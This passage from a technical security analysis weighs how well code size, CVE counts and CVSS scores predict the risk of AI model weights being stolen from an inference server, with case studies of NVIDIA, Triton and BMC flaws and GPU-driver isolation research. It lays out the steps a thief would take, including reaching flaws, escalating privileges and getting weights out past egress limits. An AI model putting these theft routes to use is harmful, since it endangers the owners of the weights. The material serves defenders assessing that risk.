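The number of local variables alone achieved over 90% of the score of all 23 metrics together. Line count wasn't among the metrics. The closest was the number of nodes in the function's syntax tree, which represents its grammatical structure, and it also did well alone. Adding the metrics to the language models barely changed their scores, which suggests the models had already learned something equivalent to size and complexity.

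A function's size therefore seems to provide much of the information that a quick classification of its text can, but that information is limited. A model with 20% precision and 20% recall would have an F1 score of 20 and miss four out of five vulnerable functions.

The study tested GPT-4o and specialised models that had to judge each function from its text, so it doesn't describe what AI models can do now. The agents that Kim and colleagues tested on Windows could run the software and confirm a flaw by making it crash. An operator with access to such agents has less need to predict where flaws are, because searching for them directly has become affordable.

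### Drivers and the rest of the kernel

For the example server, it would help to know whether drivers contain more errors than other kernel code. The best-known figures come from *An Empirical Study of Operating Systems Errors* (2001), by Chou, Yang and colleagues. They ran automatic checkers over Linux versions from 1.0 to 2.4.1 to find mistakes such as using a pointer without checking that it is valid. They then divided the number of mistakes by the number of places where a programmer could have made that mistake. Large headers full of register definitions therefore don't lower this error rate, though they would lower a count of errors per line.

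For some kinds of mistake, drivers had error rates three to seven times higher than the rest of the kernel. The longest quarter of functions had error rates two to six times those of the shortest quarter. The Firefox and Red Hat results suggest that the number of flaws grows roughly in proportion to code size, but by this measure long functions had more errors than proportional growth would predict.

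*Faults in Linux* (Palix, Thomas and colleagues, 2011) repeated the experiment on versions 2.6.0 to 2.6.33 and found that the result for drivers no longer held. Drivers still had the most faults in total because they made up so much of the code, but their fault rate had fallen below that of some other parts of the kernel, including file systems and the code for particular processors. Multiplying a driver's line count by seven therefore relies on a ratio that was out of date by 2010. Linux as a whole more than doubled in size over those versions, while its faults per line decreased.

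The checkers in these two studies examine all the code in the same way, so, unlike with CVE counts, a part of the kernel can't look clean just because nobody searched it. But the checkers detect only certain kinds of mistake, and many of those mistakes are not vulnerabilities.

Neither study covers NVIDIA's driver, whose source was closed at the time. An average over Linux's thousands of drivers, most of them small, would also be weak evidence about such a large driver from one company. Researchers can now run similar source checkers on NVIDIA's open modules and the Linux kernel, though not on the GPU firmware. This would give the first comparison of the modules and the kernel that doesn't depend on how hard people have searched each for bugs.

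### From files to whole components

An operator needs to know how many new flaws to expect in a component or how serious they will be. Predicting only whether it will have a new CVE next year isn't useful, because the answer for the Linux kernel and NVIDIA's driver is almost certainly yes. Past counts have recently predicted the number of flaws poorly. For the kernel, assuming the same count as last time worked well until the number of CVEs per version roughly doubled with Linux 7.0. For NVIDIA's display driver, the same forecast would have been too low by a factor of more than seven in September 2026.

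Some research ranks whole components. Zimmermann and colleagues cite a study of a large Cisco system in which a model ranked components using size, churn, warnings from code-checking tools and faults found in inspections. The top 18.6% of components contained 75.6% of the vulnerabilities. Shin and colleagues describe similar work on 25 components of a commercial telecommunications system, where the best model identified every vulnerable component with 8% false positives. But each study compared parts of one system, with one set of records.

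Even if longer files have more flaws within each of two projects, the project with more code can have fewer flaws overall. Suppose a closed firmware has 2 million lines and 100 flaws, and an open driver has 1 million lines and 400 flaws (invented numbers). An analyst who saw that longer files had more flaws in either project, and concluded that more code means more flaws, would wrongly expect the firmware to have more flaws than the driver.

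How well code metrics predict failures or vulnerabilities varies between projects. In *Mining Metrics to Predict Component Failures*, Nagappan, Ball and Zeller (2006) studied five Microsoft systems and found that complexity was related to failures after release, but that no single set of complexity measures was the best predictor for all five. Shin and colleagues cite a study of 14 web applications in which the relation between complexity and vulnerabilities varied greatly between applications. Zimmermann and colleagues warn that their models might not work for other products, or even for newer versions of Windows.

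Most of the inputs useful for predicting vulnerabilities are also missing for NVIDIA's firmware. Outsiders can't see how often engineers changed each file, how many people worked on it or which headers it includes. They can estimate the firmware's size from the compiled code, but complexity measures, which include size, were the weakest of the three kinds of predictor in the Red Hat kernel. Outsiders lack a reliable record of the firmware's flaws, so they can't train a model on those flaws or check its predictions.

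### The case for using size anyway

Code size is more useful for predicting the total number of vulnerabilities in a codebase than for predicting which files contain them. In *Forecasting the risk of software choices*, Budde, Paramitha and Massacci (2024) argue that code metrics can help estimate how many vulnerabilities people will find in a codebase over a period, but that identifying individual pieces of vulnerable code will probably remain infeasible for methods that aren't specific to one project. They compare this to economics, which can to some extent predict what large groups of people will do, but not what one person will.

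Budde and colleagues' model estimates the chance that somebody will publish a CVE for a Java library within a given time. It uses the library's code, the time since its release and the history of comparable libraries, and combines the estimates for all the libraries that a project depends on. They demonstrate it with 768 libraries and 1,255 CVEs. For one version of a library called XStream, the estimated risk was rising towards its peak about three months after release. A CVE followed that affected all but the newer version. This is weak evidence because it is a single success identified after the fact. The method also needs comparable software with a public history, which exists for Java libraries but not for GPU firmware.

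A line count also doesn't depend on how hard people have searched for vulnerabilities, as a CVE count does. An operator who ranked components by CVEs alone in mid-2026 would have put the GPU firmware below the kernel and the driver.

A size comparison is more reliable when the sizes differ more. Linux has more than 1,500 times as many lines as the security monitor in Argos, so the monitor would need over 1,500 times as many flaws per line to contain as many in total. That is very unlikely if both are written in C, but a change of language can make that much difference, as the low density of memory-safety flaws in Android's Rust code shows. Size is also a reliable guide when one program is a cut-down copy of the other, because removing code removes any flaws in it.

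The kernel code in use, the GPU driver and the GPU firmware on the example server are much closer in size. The largest is probably at most about three times the smallest. Chou and colleagues found that error rates differed by at least that factor between parts of a single kernel, so line counts can't be used to tell which of the three has the most flaws.

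## Whether a flaw in a component can expose the weights

A flaw matters to the owner of the weights only if a thief can use it to copy the weights. A component with 200 flaws can have fewer such flaws than a component with three, so even a perfect count of flaws would not measure the risk of theft.

### From a flaw to a theft

An attacker who wants to steal weights through a flaw has to complete four steps:

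1. Make the faulty code run on input that the attacker chooses.
2. Turn the flaw into something more useful than a crash.
3. Use the privileges gained to read the weights in unencrypted form.
4. Get the copy out of the server.

The expected number of flaws in a component that an attacker can use to steal the weights is *N* × *r* × *e* × *a* × *x*. *N* is the number of flaws, *r* is the share of flaws that the attacker can reach, and *e* is the share of reachable flaws that the attacker can exploit. *a* is the share of exploitable flaws that give access to readable weights, and *x* is the chance that the attacker can then get the weights out. Line counts and CVE counts help to estimate only *N*.

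Differences in reachability can reverse a ranking by number of flaws. In this example, with invented numbers, an attacker controls one container on a shared server:

| | GPU driver | Container tool |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws | 200 | 3 |
| Share the attacker can reach | 1% | 100% |
| Reachable flaws | 2 | 3 |

The driver has 67 times as many flaws, but the tool has more that the attacker can reach. This result depends on the share of the driver's flaws that are reachable, which few operators could estimate to within a percentage point. If the attacker could reach 2% of them instead of 1%, the driver would have four reachable flaws and would be the more dangerous of the two.

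The third factor, *a*, is close to 1 for the inference program, the host kernel and its drivers, because each can read the weights on an ordinary server. It is close to 0 for a network card that the IOMMU strictly confines.

The fourth factor depends mostly on the network. Sending out 400 billion bytes of weights takes 53 minutes at one gigabit per second, but 37 days at one megabit per second. An operator who limits outgoing traffic therefore lowers *x* for every component at once, without removing code or fixing CVEs. The limit works best on a separate machine, because an attacker with kernel privileges could remove a limit that the server itself enforces.

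### Measuring what an attacker can reach

Programs send commands to a GPU driver through device files, which the kernel presents as if they were ordinary files. On the example server, NVIDIA's Container Toolkit makes these files available in the container. A neighbouring container without GPU access can't open them, so its owner can reach almost none of the driver's flaws directly. That container can still reach much of the host kernel through system calls.

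The inference program can also reach the GPU firmware indirectly, because the driver forwards some commands to the GSP. An operator could apply the method of Kurmus and colleagues to NVIDIA's open modules by starting from the commands that a program without administrator rights may send and tracing each one through the source code. The operator could not trace a command into the firmware this way, because the firmware's source is closed.

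Some flaws can be exploited only by people who could already read the weights without them. Cybersecurity Help lists CVE-2026-24198, one of the 15 flaws in NVIDIA's May 2026 driver bulletin, as requiring a local user with high privileges. If that means administrator rights on the host, the attacker can already read the weights in memory, so this flaw adds nothing to the risk of theft on an ordinary server.

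Attacks on the GPU hardware have similar requirements. Gu and colleagues note that the published attacks they cite, which use the GPU's caches or weaknesses in its partitioning, typically assume an attacker who shares the victim's environment and has direct access to the GPU. The risk is much smaller on a server whose GPUs run one operator's model than on one that rents GPU time to strangers.

### What a severity score measures

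Operators often decide what to patch first by severity score, usually under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates each flaw from 0 to 10. The non-profit organisation FIRST maintains the system, and version 3.1 calculates the base score from eight ratings. NVIDIA scored CVE-2026-24187, a flaw in its Linux driver from the May 2026 bulletin, at 8.8. MITRE's *CVE-2026-24187* (2026), the official record, gives these ratings:

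| Property | Rating | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | Local | The attacker needs a way to run or feed a program on the machine |
| Attack complexity | Low | The attack needs no unusual conditions |
| Privileges required | Low | An ordinary user account is enough |
| User interaction | None | Nobody has to open or click anything |
| Scope | Changed | The damage extends past a security boundary |
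| Confidentiality, integrity, availability | High for all three | The attacker can read data, alter it and stop the service |

The flaw is a use-after-free, meaning the driver keeps using a piece of memory after releasing it. FIRST's *User Guide* (2019) gives a score of 7.8 to a local flaw with the same ratings but unchanged scope, so crossing the boundary adds a point.

Under the CVSS formula, the same flaw would score 9.9 if an attacker could exploit it over a network, only 1.1 points more than if the attacker had to be running a program on the server already. On a well-isolated server, an attacker may be unable to run any program. FIRST warns that the score measures severity and "should not be used alone to assess risk".

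Other ratings of the same flaw are compatible with the 8.8, even though some look lower, because a flaw can do great damage to a machine while being unlikely to attract an attacker. Cybersecurity Help rates all 15 flaws in the bulletin as low. CVELogic's *CVE-2026-24187* (2026) gives the flaw an EPSS score of 0.01%, which is a statistical forecast of the chance that attackers will use it in the next 30 days. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) recorded the technical impact as "total" and exploitation as "none" when NVIDIA published the record.

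High severity scores help somewhat to predict exploitation. Heaton (2026), in *99% of critical vulnerabilities are never exploited by anyone*, compared 400,837 published flaws with a list of 1,733 that attackers are known to have used. The list included 1.2% of the flaws that scored 9.0 or higher (626 of 54,012) and about 0.3% of all the others. But 188 of the listed flaws, about one in nine, scored below 7.0, a common threshold for patching. Heaton used current scores, and people tend to revise scores upward, so the original scores probably predicted exploitation less well.

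### An isolated site and the meaning of "local"

An operator asked NVIDIA about this flaw in a forum post titled *NVIDIA GPU Display Driver Security Bulletin (CVE-2026-24187)*. The operator's GPU servers belong to a customer in the financial sector and have no connection to outside networks. Since the flaw needs local access, the operator asked whether it had to patch these servers. Each update requires an offline transfer and a change-control process.

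The 8.8 is the same for every site, so it can't be used to answer this question. The isolation makes theft harder at the first step, because an outsider can't send the servers anything over a network, and at the last, because somebody would have to carry the weights out. It doesn't protect against an employee with an ordinary account, or against malicious software inside a container image or model file that staff bring in. Patching is more urgent if many people share the machines than if a few trusted people run only software they have checked.

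OSG's *HIGH NVIDIA GPU Display Drivers Multiple Vulnerabilities* (2026), a notice to research sites that share computing capacity, similarly tells administrators to prioritize shared GPU systems, machines with many users and machines that run untrusted workloads.

The operator's inventory also shows how much the exact driver version matters. The official record lists 535.309.01, 580.159.03 and 595.71.05 as the first fixed versions. Of the seven groups of servers in the post, three already have a fixed driver, including one with eight H100 GPUs, and three need an update. The last runs driver 575.57.08, from a series that the record doesn't list. The record marks unlisted versions as unaffected by default, so a scanning tool might report this driver as safe. That conclusion would be risky, because a vendor can omit an old series simply because it no longer supports it.

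CERT/CC's *Attack Vector*, a reference page from the vulnerability coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, defines a local attack as one that works through the ability to read, write or execute on the machine. The attacker doesn't have to be near the machine, since a remote login is enough, and so is tricking somebody into opening a malicious document. A distant attacker who has taken over the inference program also has local access, because that program is allowed to send commands to the driver.

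Under FIRST's rule for scoring such combinations, an analyst takes the ease of attack from the first flaw and the damage from the second. If the first flaw lets anyone on the network take over the inference program without logging in, its combination with CVE-2026-24187 scores 10.0.

An attacker often wouldn't need the second flaw, the one in the driver, because the inference program already holds the weights. It is useful if the attacker controls some other program with GPU access, such as another customer's container, or wants the weights of other models on the same host. It may also help if the operator has blocked the inference program from sending large amounts of data, because the attacker could use kernel privileges to remove a block enforced on the same machine.

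### Whether the measurements would have pointed to known flaws

Four groups of documented attacks and flaws give a small test of size and vulnerability history:

| Case | Would size have pointed to it? | Would past CVEs? |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Container Toolkit, 2024 and 2025 | No | Yes, for the 2025 flaw |
| Triton inference program, 2025 and 2026 | No | Yes, for the 2026 flaws |
| Management controller, CVE-2024-54085 | No | Yes |
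| Bit flips in GPU memory, 2025 and 2026 | No | No |

These cases show what a ranking by code size can miss. They are famous because the flaws were serious, so we can't use them to estimate how often such a ranking would succeed.

In 2025, the security company Wiz found a flaw in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit that let a malicious container gain full administrator rights on the host. According to Wiz's *NVIDIAScape*, if a cloud company runs several customers' containers on the same GPU servers, one customer could use the flaw to steal the models of all the others. Wiz had reported a similar flaw, CVE-2024-0132, the year before.

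The Toolkit's package is about 8 million bytes, less than 1% of the size of the CUDA libraries, so a ranking by size would have put it near the bottom. The flaw came from the way the Toolkit prepares a container, not from a memory error, so rewriting the code in Rust would not by itself have removed it. The Toolkit is dangerous because it runs with high privileges and handles container images that other people supply, which line and byte counts don't measure.

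The published ratings are also a poor guide to who could attack. MITRE's *CVE-2025-23266* (2025) gives the flaw a score of 9.0 and lists its attack vector as "adjacent network", which normally means an attacker on the same local network. Wiz advises operators to ignore internet exposure when deciding which hosts to patch first, because the attack arrives inside the container image. An operator who builds every image from checked sources faces much less risk from this flaw than one who runs images from customers.

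Outsiders send requests directly to an inference program, so its flaws are among the easiest to reach. Wiz's *Breaking NVIDIA Triton* describes three flaws that an attacker could combine to take over NVIDIA's Triton inference server over the network without logging in. The first was an error message that revealed too much, which an analyst assessing each flaw separately would probably have ranked low. Wiz lists model theft first among the possible results.

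NVIDIA fixed more than a dozen Triton flaws on the same day in August 2025, according to SecurityWeek's *Nvidia Triton Vulnerabilities Pose Big Risk to AI Models*. A newly hired researcher at the security company Trail of Bits found two of the flaws fixed that month, which scored 9.8 each. The researcher chose AI software because it was among the targets of Pwn2Own, a hacking contest, according to Trail of Bits' *Uncovering memory corruption in NVIDIA Triton (as a new hire)* (2025). Wiz reported its 2025 Toolkit flaw at the same contest. The contest's choice of targets therefore explains part of the rise in CVEs for these programs.

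The researcher found that these two flaws could crash the service, which would not expose the weights. The researcher also thought it realistic that an attacker could use them to run code. The 9.8 severity score does not distinguish between demonstrated and possible effects.

A ranking by size would have put the kernel or the CUDA libraries first. Triton's flaws from 2025 were a correct sign that it had more. NVIDIA fixed more of them in May 2026, and in September the Cyber Centre warned that versions up to 26.06 were vulnerable. SGLang, which runs on the example server, has none of these particular flaws, but it receives outside requests in the same way.

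**Management controller.** CVE-2024-54085 is a flaw in MegaRAC, the management-controller software that AMI supplies to many server makers. It lets a remote attacker bypass the login check. It has the maximum severity score of 10.0, according to Censys' *July 2 Advisory*.

Attackers have used this flaw. On 25 June 2025, CISA (2025) added it to the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, its list of flaws with evidence of real attacks. Eclypsium, the firmware security company that discovered the flaw, says in *A Historic First* that it was the first management-controller flaw on the list.

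Vulnerability history led directly to this flaw, which Eclypsium found while examining AMI's fix for a similar one from 2023, according to Daily Security Review's *CISA Confirms Active Exploitation of Critical AMI MegaRAC BMC Vulnerability*. Code size would not have helped find it, because the flaw is in a login check, which can fail in a small program as easily as in a large one. Eclypsium also noted that AMI doesn't encrypt the firmware, which makes an attack fairly simple to develop. The lack of encryption also makes the firmware easier for analysts to measure.

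By the time AMI released a fix in March 2025, researchers had found more than 1,000 vulnerable controllers exposed to the internet. An operator can make the flaw much harder to reach by keeping the controller on a separate management network. On the example server, an attacker who took over the controller would still need to take further steps to read the weights, such as installing altered boot firmware and restarting the machine. The controller's own network connection might then let the attacker send the weights out past the monitoring on the main network.

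Repeatedly reading the same rows of a memory chip can flip bits in neighbouring rows, an effect called Rowhammer. In 2025, University of Toronto researchers demonstrated it in the memory of an NVIDIA workstation GPU with an attack named GPUHammer. Flipping a bit in a model's weights can ruin its answers but does not reveal the weights. To steal them with Rowhammer, an attacker has to change something that controls access, such as the GPU's page tables, which determine which memory each program may use. Attacks published in 2026 targeted those tables.

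Rowhammer is a weakness in the physical memory cells, so a GPU can be vulnerable even if its driver's code is perfect. Neither a line count nor a history of software CVEs would reveal it. Rowhammer had been a known problem in ordinary computer memory since 2014, so a hardware engineer would have had more reason to expect it in GPUs than somebody reading the driver's security bulletins. The attacker needs to run a program on the GPU. Data-centre GPUs also have error-correcting memory, which repairs single flipped bits and makes the attack harder.

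### How often attackers use published flaws

VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) identifies 495 flaws for which the first evidence of exploitation appeared in the first half of 2026. That equals 1.4% of the CVEs published in that period, down from a peak of 2.7% in late 2023. The number of exploited flaws grew by 10% from the previous half-year, while the number of CVEs grew by 45%. Cornelißen's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) reports that by November the year had produced twice as many CVEs as all of 2025, and the share was still about 1.4%.

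The 1.4% is not the chance that attackers will use a given flaw from 2026. Of the 495 exploited flaws, 148 had CVEs more than a year old, and attackers may yet use many of this year's flaws. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of exploited vulnerabilities, does not divide the two counts, on the grounds that more organisations can now issue CVEs, which raises the number published without any change in what attackers do.

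The average also hides large differences between kinds of software. A third of the 495 flaws were in content management systems, the programs that run websites, and many of those were in WordPress plugins. Attackers can reach such programs from anywhere, but to exploit most kernel flaws they must already have access to the machine.

CISA's list has 32 entries for the Linux kernel, nine of them from the past 12 months, according to 0dayNews' *Vendor Exploitation Scorecard*. Those nine are equivalent to less than 0.1% of the 9,787 kernel CVEs for 2026. But the list is incomplete. VulnCheck runs deliberately vulnerable machines to attract attackers, and only 12 of the 61 newly exploited flaws it observed there were on CISA's list. If the list also misses four out of five exploited kernel flaws, the share rises to about 0.5%, still well below the average.

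A small share of exploited flaws doesn't make the kernel safe, because one is enough. Among the kernel entries are:

- Copy Fail, a nine-year-old flaw with a score of 7.8 that gives an ordinary user full administrator rights, as Lifeboat Foundation's *CISA Adds Actively Exploited Linux Root Access Bug CVE-2026–31431 to KEV* describes.
- A flaw in nf_tables, part of the kernel's firewall, that ransomware gangs have used, according to ThaiCERT's *CISA Warns of Critical Linux Kernel Vulnerability Exploited by Ransomware Gangs*.
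- CVE-2024-53104, which WA SOC's *CISA Adds One Known Exploited Vulnerability* (2025) also scores at 7.8. It is in the driver for USB cameras, which an inference server has no reason to load.

A published exploit is weaker evidence than a real attack. UW–Madison's *Linux Kernel Privilege Escalation to Root Vulnerabilities Tracker* (2026) lists public exploits for Copy Fail, Dirty Frag and Dirty Decrypt, but records real attacks only for Copy Fail. It also lists a 2026 flaw in RDS, the network protocol that the 2010 exploit targeted.

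How quickly attackers exploit a flaw also matters. For the exploited kernel flaws, the median time from publication to CISA's listing was 465 days. Across all software, VulnCheck puts the median time from publication to the first evidence of exploitation at 80 days, down from 120 in 2025. Nearly four in ten of the 495 flaws had such evidence no later than 31 days after publication. Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) reports that organisations take a median of 43 days to patch, which is too slow for those flaws.

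So far, attackers have exploited flaws found with help from AI tools at about the usual rate. VulnCheck traced 1,061 CVEs to AI-assisted discovery and found evidence that 14 of them (1.3%) had been exploited.

There is much less evidence of attacks on NVIDIA's software. NVIDIA is not among the 14 vendors with the most additions to CISA's list in the past year, so it had at most five additions. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-24187* (2026) shows that the driver flaw with the 8.8 score is not on the list. CISA had recorded no exploitation of the 2025 Container Toolkit flaw when NVIDIA published it. VulnCheck counts 28 exploited flaws in AI products for the first half of 2026. The products it names include Ollama, a program for running models, and Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, but none from NVIDIA.

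### Why phones may not resemble servers

GPU drivers have a much worse record on phones. *Deprivileging Low-Level GPU Drivers Efficiently with User-Space Processes and CHERI Compartments* (Metzger, Markettos and colleagues) cites Google's finding that four of the nine Android zero-days used for privilege escalation in 2023 were in GPU drivers. A zero-day is a flaw that attackers use before the software's maker has released a fix. With only nine cases, chance could account for much of that share, which has a 95% confidence interval of 14% to 79%.

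Almost every phone app needs to draw on the screen, so Android lets apps send commands to the GPU driver while blocking many other routes into the kernel. An attacker can therefore reach the driver as soon as someone installs their app. On a dedicated inference server, the operator chooses which programs use the GPU, so an outsider has to take over one of them first. By then the attacker may already have access to the weights, and so have less reason to attack the driver.

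Phone GPUs also run different driver code. They generally come from companies such as Arm and Qualcomm, each with its own driver, so flaws in those drivers are weak evidence about NVIDIA's. Metzger and colleagues add that some phones receive security updates only for a short time and after long delays, which makes a phone driver flaw useful to attackers for longer.

A cloud server that rents GPU time to many customers is more like a phone, because strangers can run their own programs on the GPU and send commands to its driver. The Android record is a reason to take driver flaws seriously on such a server, even though there is little evidence of attacks on NVIDIA's driver.

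### Thefts that need no flaw

As of December 2026, nobody is publicly known to have stolen a model's weights through a flaw in one of the example server's components. Wiz named model theft as a possible result of the flaws it found, but it reported them to NVIDIA so the company could fix them. The lack of known cases is weak evidence of safety, because copying the weights leaves the original in place, and the owner may never notice the theft or may choose not to announce it.

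People with legitimate access can leak weights without exploiting a flaw. In March 2023, Meta's LLaMA weights appeared on a public forum about a week after the company began giving them to approved researchers. An engineer with permission to download the weights, or an administrator who controls the host kernel, could also leak them.

An outsider who steals credentials, such as passwords or access keys, gains the access they provide. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe one such attack, the takeover of a cloud administrator's account, which doesn't require anything on the inference server to fail. VulnCheck observed attackers who broke into Langflow and collected credentials, probably for AI services such as OpenAI's and Claude. They also installed software to mine cryptocurrency and tried to move on to other machines.

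Exploited flaws were the most common way into an organisation in Verizon's 2026 study of data breaches, but they accounted for only 31% of the breaches, according to Tenable. The study covered breaches of all kinds of data, and thefts of weights may follow a different pattern. To assess the routes that need no flaw, the owner has to count the people and accounts that can copy the weights or obtain the key, and an inventory of the server's software doesn't include those counts.

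## What smaller or isolated drivers do to the measurements and to the risk

Several research groups have built GPU software with much less trusted code than an ordinary driver. Their prototypes can help test whether line count measures risk, because if it does, the weights should become safer whenever the count falls. Whether the weights become safer depends mostly on where the removed code went.

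### Splitting the driver in two

*Glider* divides a Linux GPU driver into a trusted part and an untrusted library. The trusted part stays in the host kernel, where it starts the GPU, gives one program at a time control of it, and confines that program to its own memory. The library does the rest of the driver's work, such as managing buffers and submitting instructions to the GPU. Each program loads its own copy of the library into its process.

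| Measure | Radeon, old driver | Radeon, Glider | Intel, old driver | Intel, Glider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted lines, with headers | 55,000 | 36,000 | 39,000 | 24,000 |
| Trusted lines, without headers | 34,000 | 18,000 | 30,000 | 17,000 |
| Calls that the trusted code offers | 56 | 9 | 68 | 7 |

Glider reduced the trusted code by 47% for the Radeon GPU and 43% for the Intel GPU, not counting headers. About half of Glider's trusted lines, counting headers, set display modes. This code had to stay in the kernel because it involves voltages and clocks that an untrusted program could misuse. A server without a screen could omit it.

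Part of the reduction comes from leaving one check out of the trusted part. The old Radeon driver inspects the instructions that programs send to the GPU and rejects those that refer to certain high register numbers. Glider's designers concluded that this check catches mistakes rather than attacks. Restoring it would add a few thousand lines.

On a server where several customers rent GPU time, the split lowers the risk. A malicious customer can corrupt their own copy of the library, but can reach anyone else's data only by finding a flaw in the smaller trusted part or in the GPU.

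For a server with a single inference program, the trusted line count hardly changes. The library runs in the same process as the inference program, so a malicious library could read the weights directly. The owner therefore still has to trust both halves of the driver, plus about 4,000 lines that Glider added for the Radeon GPU.

### Counting the ways in

The number of calls fell by 84% for Radeon and 90% for Intel, much more than the number of lines. Calls matter because an attacker outside the driver can reach its code only through them. In *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces*, Howard, Pincus and Wing proposed comparing versions of a system by counting opportunities for attack instead of bugs or vulnerability reports.

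Manadhata, Tan and colleagues (2007), in *An Approach to Measuring A System's Attack Surface*, turned this idea into a procedure, and Manadhata and Wing (2011), in *An Attack Surface Metric*, published a journal version. The procedure starts by listing three kinds of resource that an attacker could use:

- **Methods:** functions that receive data from outside the system or send data out.
- **Channels:** connections to the system, such as network sockets.
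- **Data items:** stored data, such as files, that both the system and the attacker can use.

The analyst then divides the damage an attacker could do through each resource by the effort needed to access it. For a method, the damage depends on the privileges it runs with, and the effort depends on the access rights a caller needs. The analyst adds up the ratios for each kind of resource to get three totals. Manadhata and colleagues call a plain count of resources misleading, because it treats a method with administrator rights like one without them.

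Suppose a call that runs with kernel privileges has a damage value of 5, a call that runs in an ordinary process has a value of 1, and the effort is 1 for both. These values are invented, and each call counts as one method:

| Design | Calls | Damage per call | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old Radeon driver | 56 | 5 | 280 |
| Glider's trusted part | 9 | 5 | 45 |
| Old driver, moved unchanged into an ordinary process | 56 | 1 | 56 |

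Moving the driver out of the kernel lowers the total by 80%, although the numbers of lines and calls stay the same. The real benefit would be smaller because the driver would need new kernel calls.

Interface counts also have limits. One of Glider's nine calls lets a program read or write any register on an approved list, so it replaces many more specific calls. A large attack surface also doesn't mean that the code has many flaws. Manadhata and colleagues say that their measure does not represent code quality, and they intend it only for comparing similar systems.

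For model weights, privilege is also a poor measure of damage. The inference program runs without administrator rights and would get a low damage value, yet it holds the weights. An owner who uses this method should set the damage values according to access to the weights.

### Moving the driver out of the kernel

Metzger and colleagues moved the open-source Panfrost driver for Arm's Mali GPUs from the kernel into an ordinary process. Programs that use the GPU now send messages to that process instead of calling the kernel. A small kernel component still manages the GPU's page tables. The kernel also runs short programs in a restricted interpreter to acknowledge signals from the GPU, because waking the driver process each time would take too long.

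A malicious driver running in the kernel can give a program administrator rights with two lines of code that overwrite the user ID the kernel stores for that program. If the driver runs in its own process instead, it can't reach that record or call the kernel's internal functions. It also can't edit the GPU's page tables, which a driver in the kernel could use to make the GPU copy any program's memory.

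This protection made compute programs 7.9% slower on average, with a range from 0.1% to 48.2%. Programs that gave the GPU many short tasks and waited for each one to finish slowed down the most. A program that prepares its next task while the GPU is working can hide much of the delay. The tests used a mobile GPU and did not include a language model. A variant for CHERI, an experimental processor design that limits which memory each pointer can reach, reduced the average slowdown to 6%.

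The driver probably still has access to the weights. The page-table component prevents it from mapping arbitrary memory, but the weights are in GPU buffers, which the driver creates and manages. The design also lets the driver map these buffers into its own memory. Metzger and colleagues set out to stop attackers from taking over the kernel, not to hide a program's data from the driver. The software trusted for secrecy therefore still includes the driver.

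Isolation can still make it harder for a thief to export a copy of the weights. The driver process needs no network connection, and an operator can use an existing sandbox to deny it one. A driver that was malicious from the start would then need help to export the weights. An attacker who broke into the driver from a neighbouring container may already have that help, because the driver could pass the weights back to that container.

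The line count moved in the wrong direction:

| Code | Lines before | Lines after |
|---|---|---|
| Original driver, in the kernel | 3,209 | 0 |
| General framework for GPU drivers, in the kernel | 0 | 2,669 |
| Restricted interpreter, in the kernel | 0 | 1,020 |
| Page-table component, in the kernel | 0 | 822 |
| **Total in the kernel** | **3,209** | **4,511** |
| Driver in its own process | 0 | 2,790 |

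The kernel code grew by 41%, even though the change removed the driver's kernel privileges. Other GPU drivers could share the framework and, presumably, the interpreter. With two drivers of this size, the kernel would have 5,333 lines instead of 6,418. The saving would be much larger for a driver as big as NVIDIA's, provided its page-table code is a small part of the whole.

### Keeping the driver away from the data

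*Honeycomb* (Mai, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) went further and aimed to keep data secret even if the GPU driver is malicious. The system runs the application in a confidential virtual machine and the driver in a separate virtual machine with its own copy of Linux. A security monitor beneath the driver checks every command the driver sends to the GPU, records which application owns each page of GPU memory, and blocks the driver from giving one application's memory to another. A second monitor, next to the application, encrypts data on its way to the GPU.

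Honeycomb also checks the programs that run on the GPU. For example, a program might have 128 blocks of 256 threads, with each thread writing one four-byte number. Together the threads write 131,072 bytes from a starting address. If that address is at least 131,072 bytes below the end of the permitted region, no write can go past the end. A validator proves this kind of statement from the compiled code before the program runs, and the monitor checks the actual starting address at each launch.

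The validator can't predict an address that the program reads from memory as it runs, so developers have to add a check in such places. The language model BERT needed no added checks and ran about 2% slower.

Mai and colleagues count 82,738 trusted lines in Honeycomb and about 1.5 million in Linux with the AMD driver, 18 times as many. They counted only the Linux code for this type of processor and GPU, which makes the comparison fairer than one with the whole source tree. Rust's runtime code makes up 50,864 of Honeycomb's lines. (The listed parts add up to 82,378, so two digits of the total are probably swapped.)

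The count leaves out some software that matters for protecting weights. AMD's closed firmware must still be trusted, because the GPU checks only its signature. The Linux kernel in the application's virtual machine must also be trusted, unless the second monitor can hide the weights from it. Adding the 845,000 lines that Mai and colleagues give for the core of Linux would raise the total to about 928,000 and lower the reduction from 94% to 38%.

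The prototype supports a single consumer GPU, the AMD RX 6900 XT, and does not cover side channels, which leak data through effects such as timing. AMD has not published the correct startup sequence for this GPU, so the researchers recorded the driver's normal behavior and studied its source code to write rules for the monitor. In the process they found five flaws in the driver, which AMD's developers confirmed and fixed. These fixes directly improved security, and they came from examining the driver closely rather than from reducing a count.

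### Replaying a recording

*GPUReplay* (Park and Lin, 2021) removes nearly all GPU software from the device that runs the model. A neural network usually gives the GPU the same sequence of jobs whatever its input, so a developer can run the network once with the full software and record every register access and the contents of GPU memory. The device then needs only a small replayer, which inserts new input and repeats the recorded steps.

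The replayer, a 50 KB program with a few thousand lines of source, replaces a 48 MB library and a 45,000-line driver. Park and Lin tested it with 33 neural networks, which ran between 68% faster and 15% slower than with the original software.

This works on phones and small devices because the GPU shares the main processor's memory, runs one job at a time and serves only one program at a time. By default, the GPU's model and firmware version must also match those used for the recording. A server for large language models combines varying numbers of requests of different lengths, so its operator would probably need a great many recordings.

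The 48 MB library and the driver remain on the developer's machine. Park and Lin argue that they are safer there, because an attacker has to break into the software supply chain to reach them. But the replayer doesn't interpret most of what it replays, so a malicious library on the developer's machine could add code to the recording that hides pieces of the weights in the model's answers. The library therefore still counts as trusted software, even though examining the device wouldn't reveal it.

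*Safe and Practical GPU Acceleration in TrustZone* (2021), a later version, moves the recording to a virtual machine in the cloud and uses a 30 KB replayer in the protected part of an Arm processor. As Park and Lin (2023) explain, the cloud machine has no GPU and sends its commands to the one in the device. The trusted code on the device is tiny, but the owner now also depends on a cloud service.

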